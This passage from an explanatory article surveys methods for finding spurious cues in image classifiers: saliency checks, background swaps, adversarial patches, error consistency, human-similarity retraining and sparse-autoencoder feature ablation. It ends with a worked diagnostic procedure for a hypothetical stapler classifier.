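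A method that fails these checks can still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. It describes pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps were clearly different from those for a random network. In a photograph with a single central object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight the same pixels, so the checks can't easily distinguish them.

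### Cues that nobody has thought of

Anyone who already suspects a tag can check whether the map highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand and knee X-rays and on dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the pictures with one label. To confirm that a classifier relied on the cue, they inserted it into pictures that the classifier had given other labels, and counted the classifier as reliant if more than 85% switched to the cue's label. To count as normal, a classifier had to switch less than 10% of the time for every cue and label.

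They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the similarity for dog pictures that contained the tag, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and two random images score close to 0.

| Method | Classifier that relies on the tag | Classifier that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
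| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of several noisy copies of a picture, and integrated gradients adds up gradients over scaled versions of the picture. All four methods highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the classifier relied on it. The differences were larger for the hand X-rays, where guided backpropagation scored 0.81 and 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed that a classifier depended on background blur. A faint pixel pattern is even harder to see than blur, so a heat map is a poor way to look for one.

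The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. Some participants learned beforehand which kinds of cue to watch for. Among those who didn't, the median rating for a tag-reliant or otherwise faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three explanation methods tested. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so the explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Only informed participants using a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a classifier's answer depends on a user-defined concept, so it can test for reliance on tags only if someone has thought of tags.

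*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether an explanation reveals an unknown cue, and argues that some methods may be effective. But a method could pass such a test without helping in practice if it picks up a difference that people can't interpret.

### Editing the photograph

Changing the photograph is a more direct test than a heat map because it measures what the classifier does. A heat map is calculated from the network, and its meaning depends on the method's assumptions. If removing a tag and leaving the rest of the picture alone changes the label, the tag affected that label, however the network works inside.

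Removing a cue and adding it can give different results. Suppose a classifier answers "stapler" whenever it finds either a stapler's outline or a wooden desk. Removing the desk from a photograph of a stapler doesn't change the answer, because the outline is still there. But the classifier would also answer "stapler" for a photograph of an empty wooden desk, which would show that it uses the desk as a cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both, removing the tag from horse photographs and adding it to the car.

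Edits also introduce unintended changes. Pasting a stapler into another scene creates artificial edges and mismatched lighting, and removing it leaves a hole to fill. A fair test would paste the stapler onto another wooden desk as well as into a bathroom sink. If accuracy falls from 96% to 93% on the second desk and to 60% in the sink, the cutting and pasting probably explains about 3 points of the 36-point loss in the sink, and the new surroundings explain most of the rest.

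A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail when the background is swapped. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the Waterbirds training set has 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these pictures and wrong on all 240 in the two small groups. Researchers therefore often report accuracy for the group where the classifier does worst.

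A background swap tests a cue that someone already suspects. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an adversarial search to suggest new cues. They looked for a patch, covering one-sixteenth of the picture, that would make a ResNet-50 label photographs of bees as "fly". Adjusting the patch's pixels directly produced fine patterns and no recognisable object. They then generated patches by adjusting the internal features of the picture generator BigGAN, and these patches contained coloured circles.

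From the circles in the artificial patch, the researchers guessed that the network associates a bee next to colourful balls with flies. To test this with a natural image, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into photographs of bees. In one example, the network's answer changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. The guess could easily have been wrong, since the artificial patch might have worked because of some hidden pattern rather than its circles.

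That example doesn't show how often the attack works. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures for it and displayed the six bee photographs, out of 50, in which confidence in "fly" rose most. They describe their evaluation as a proof of concept. In a separate baseline with randomly chosen target labels, pasting in an ordinary picture of the target object produced an average confidence of only 0.24% in its label. So pasting in a picture of an object doesn't usually make the model choose that object's label. The effect also depended on the original scene, as the patches that caused traffic lights to be classified as flies looked different from those that worked on bees.

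### Searching all of ImageNet

Studying one pair of labels at a time would take too long for ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi examined only the five units that mattered most for each of 232 labels, taken from the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They showed crowd workers the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, with the active region highlighted, and asked whether the region was part of the object. The workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 units responded to something else, such as the fingers in pictures of a "Band Aid".

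Finding a unit that responds to fingers doesn't prove that fingers alone can produce the label. Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether cues alone can do so more directly in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022). For each of 100 labels, they collected 75 photographs that show a suspected cue without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. If a classifier labels the feeder photograph "hummingbird", it must be using something other than the bird.

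Both searches reduce human labelling, but someone still has to decide whether each cue belongs to the object. They can also only find cues that people recognise when they see them. Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained network, whose units tend to respond to visible things. This makes the cues easier to recognise, but it makes the search less likely to find the fragile patterns that an ordinary network uses.

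### Comparing mistakes and judgements with people's

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can fail on quite different photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure of this in 2020, called error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which a person and a network are either both right or both wrong, and subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

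κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the person is right with probability a and the network with probability b, the agreement expected by chance is a · b + (1 − a) · (1 − b). When both are right 80% of the time, it is 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 76% of the images, κ is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A κ of 0 means they share no more mistakes than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that convolutional networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but their consistency with people was only slightly above chance.

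A low κ suggests that people and networks tend to misclassify different images, but it doesn't identify the cue responsible. People and networks can also have a high κ without using the same cues, since both may misclassify a dark photograph for different reasons. κ is unreliable when there are few errors. If both are 99% accurate on 1,000 photographs, each makes only about ten mistakes, and a few mislabelled images can change the result. Researchers can get more disagreements without damaging pictures by using images designed to divide classifiers, like those of Reznik and colleagues.

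People and networks can also be compared on what they consider similar. In an odd-one-out test, each picks which of three pictures doesn't belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people picked the starfish, but most vision models picked the cat, apparently because they gave more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

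The two researchers work at Google DeepMind, which published a method in November 2025 for retraining models with such judgements. Psychologists had already collected millions of them in a dataset called THINGS, but these covered only a few thousand images. A large model trained directly on so few images soon fits their details and loses earlier skills. The researchers therefore proceeded in stages:

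1. They kept a pretrained model, SigLIP-SO400M, unchanged and trained a small additional component on the human judgements.
2. They used the result as a teacher to produce millions of new judgements about a million other images, a dataset they call AligNet.
3. They trained other vision models, the students, to match these judgements.

The retrained students agreed with people substantially more often on several tests, including a new set of odd-one-out questions and a task of arranging many pictures by similarity. They tended to be more uncertain on questions that took people longer to answer. Lampinen and Greff also report that the students got better at learning a category from a single picture and at classifying pictures from unfamiliar sources.

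The retrained models did better on unfamiliar pictures, as we would expect if they relied less on shortcuts. But the improvement doesn't show which cues they stopped using, or whether they resist small perturbations. They were also trained on a teacher model's predictions of human judgements, so they could have learned the teacher's errors. And grouping a cat with a fox rather than a starfish, as people do, doesn't guarantee that a model recognises the cat by its shape, so it would still be worth testing the model with the cat on a new background.

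### Switching off features inside the network

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton and Lewis used to study crowding, can also help locate a suspected cue inside a network. The autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output x as a sum of directions,

x ≈ f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … + b,

where each n is a direction, each f is the amount of it present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors and large amounts, so most of the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers look at the pictures that make one f large and give the feature a name, such as "water". *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such names as hypotheses for controlled experiments. The usual experiment sets f to zero, runs the rest of the network and looks at what changes.

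In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) switched off background features in CLIP and measured its accuracy on Waterbirds. To find these features, they split the training pictures by background and selected the autoencoder features that were more active, on average, in pictures with the background cue. They switched these off in one layer at a time. In the best layer, accuracy on the worst group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.0%. When the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, the worst group reached 36.6%, still well below the 50% that guessing would give with two labels. The same procedure with the network's own units, instead of autoencoder features, left the worst group at 22.4%.

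The method worked better for written text, a more sharply defined cue. CLIP can mistake an object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" across the photograph. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 of 49,152 features, chosen because they responded to writing. Accuracy on three collections of such photographs rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

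Other ways of splitting up CLIP's output may remove more of a background cue. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) divides the output into 50 concepts and reports that removing those linked to backgrounds improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. Both studies show that researchers can find and weaken a cue they already know about, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

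Switching off one feature may also have too little effect to change a label. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching off a feature never changed the predicted type of aircraft, even in the 50 pictures that activated that feature most. Switching off one of the tested features reduced the evidence for the correct label more than switching off the others did. A classifier may combine many such features, so an unchanged label doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature that was switched off.

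Another risk is that a feature belongs partly to the autoencoder rather than to the network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting weights, and matched each feature with the one in another autoencoder that pointed in the most similar direction. Li then removed each feature and its match separately and compared their effects on the network's output. If the first removal changes the output by δ and the second by δ′, the error is

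Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²,

summed over a set of images. Li counted the two removals as equivalent if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a second change in the same direction but half as large only just qualifies. Across three combinations of network, layer and autoencoder size, between 12% and 70% of the pairs qualified. None did when the second autoencoder's directions were random. Some features evidently do reflect the network, but someone who finds a "desk" feature should check that a second autoencoder contains one whose removal has the same effect.

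### A procedure for the stapler

Suppose a developer has 200 photographs of staplers on wooden desks, all labelled correctly, and a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 changes every label to "laptop". People still see staplers. The cheapest checks come first, and the early ones decide whether the later ones are worth doing:

1. Crop and tilt the altered photographs slightly. If most return to "stapler", suspect a bug. The unaltered photographs need the same treatment, to confirm that the classifier can handle it.
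2. Give the altered photographs to several copies of the classifier, retrained from different starting weights. If hardly any copy answers "laptop", the perturbation probably exploits a bug in the original.
3. If the copies are fooled too, add the perturbation to the desk alone and then to the stapler alone. This shows where the change has to be, but a faint pattern on the desk isn't necessarily a visible background cue.
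4. Remove the perturbation. Move the staplers to other wooden desks and to bathroom sinks, and photograph some empty desks. A heat map can suggest other objects to remove.
5. Repeat the fixed-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with the classifier's own training photographs. If the new network classifies ordinary photographs well, the perturbations contain patterns that predict the labels.
6. Photograph more staplers and laptops with other cameras and in other rooms, and repeat the test of the new network on them. If its accuracy collapses, the patterns may be shortcuts as well as fragile.

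| Result | Background cue | Fragile pixel pattern | Bug in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs after a slight crop or tilt | Mostly "laptop" | Mostly "laptop" | Mostly "stapler" |
| Altered photographs given to retrained copies | Often "laptop" | Often "laptop" | Rarely "laptop" |
| Unaltered staplers moved to sinks | Many errors | Few extra errors | Few extra errors |
| New network trained on the wrong labels | Classifies ordinary photographs if the attack changed the cue | Classifies ordinary photographs | Fails on ordinary photographs |

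Suppose the copies answer "laptop" for 120 of the 200 altered photographs, and perturbing only the desk fools the original classifier on 150 of them. If the classifier also recognises 93% of unaltered staplers on other desks but only 60% in sinks, it probably depends on the desk and recognises it by a texture that the attack can change. If it recognises 92% of the staplers in sinks, a fragile pattern is the more likely explanation, even though the pattern lies on the desk. If the copies instead answer "laptop" for only 3 of the 200, a bug is the best explanation for these flips. The classifier might still depend on the desk in other photographs, so the sink test would be worth doing in that case too.

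The results may also fit none of the columns. For example, the copies might be fooled while the new network fails on ordinary photographs. The networks could then share a flaw in how they store features, as in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments on crowding, or the new network might have learned the visible staplers instead of the perturbations. To tell these apart, the developer could test the new network on ordinary photographs of staplers and mugs. If it labels the staplers "laptop", it has learned the visible object. If it labels the mugs "laptop" instead, the perturbation probably contained evidence for a mug.
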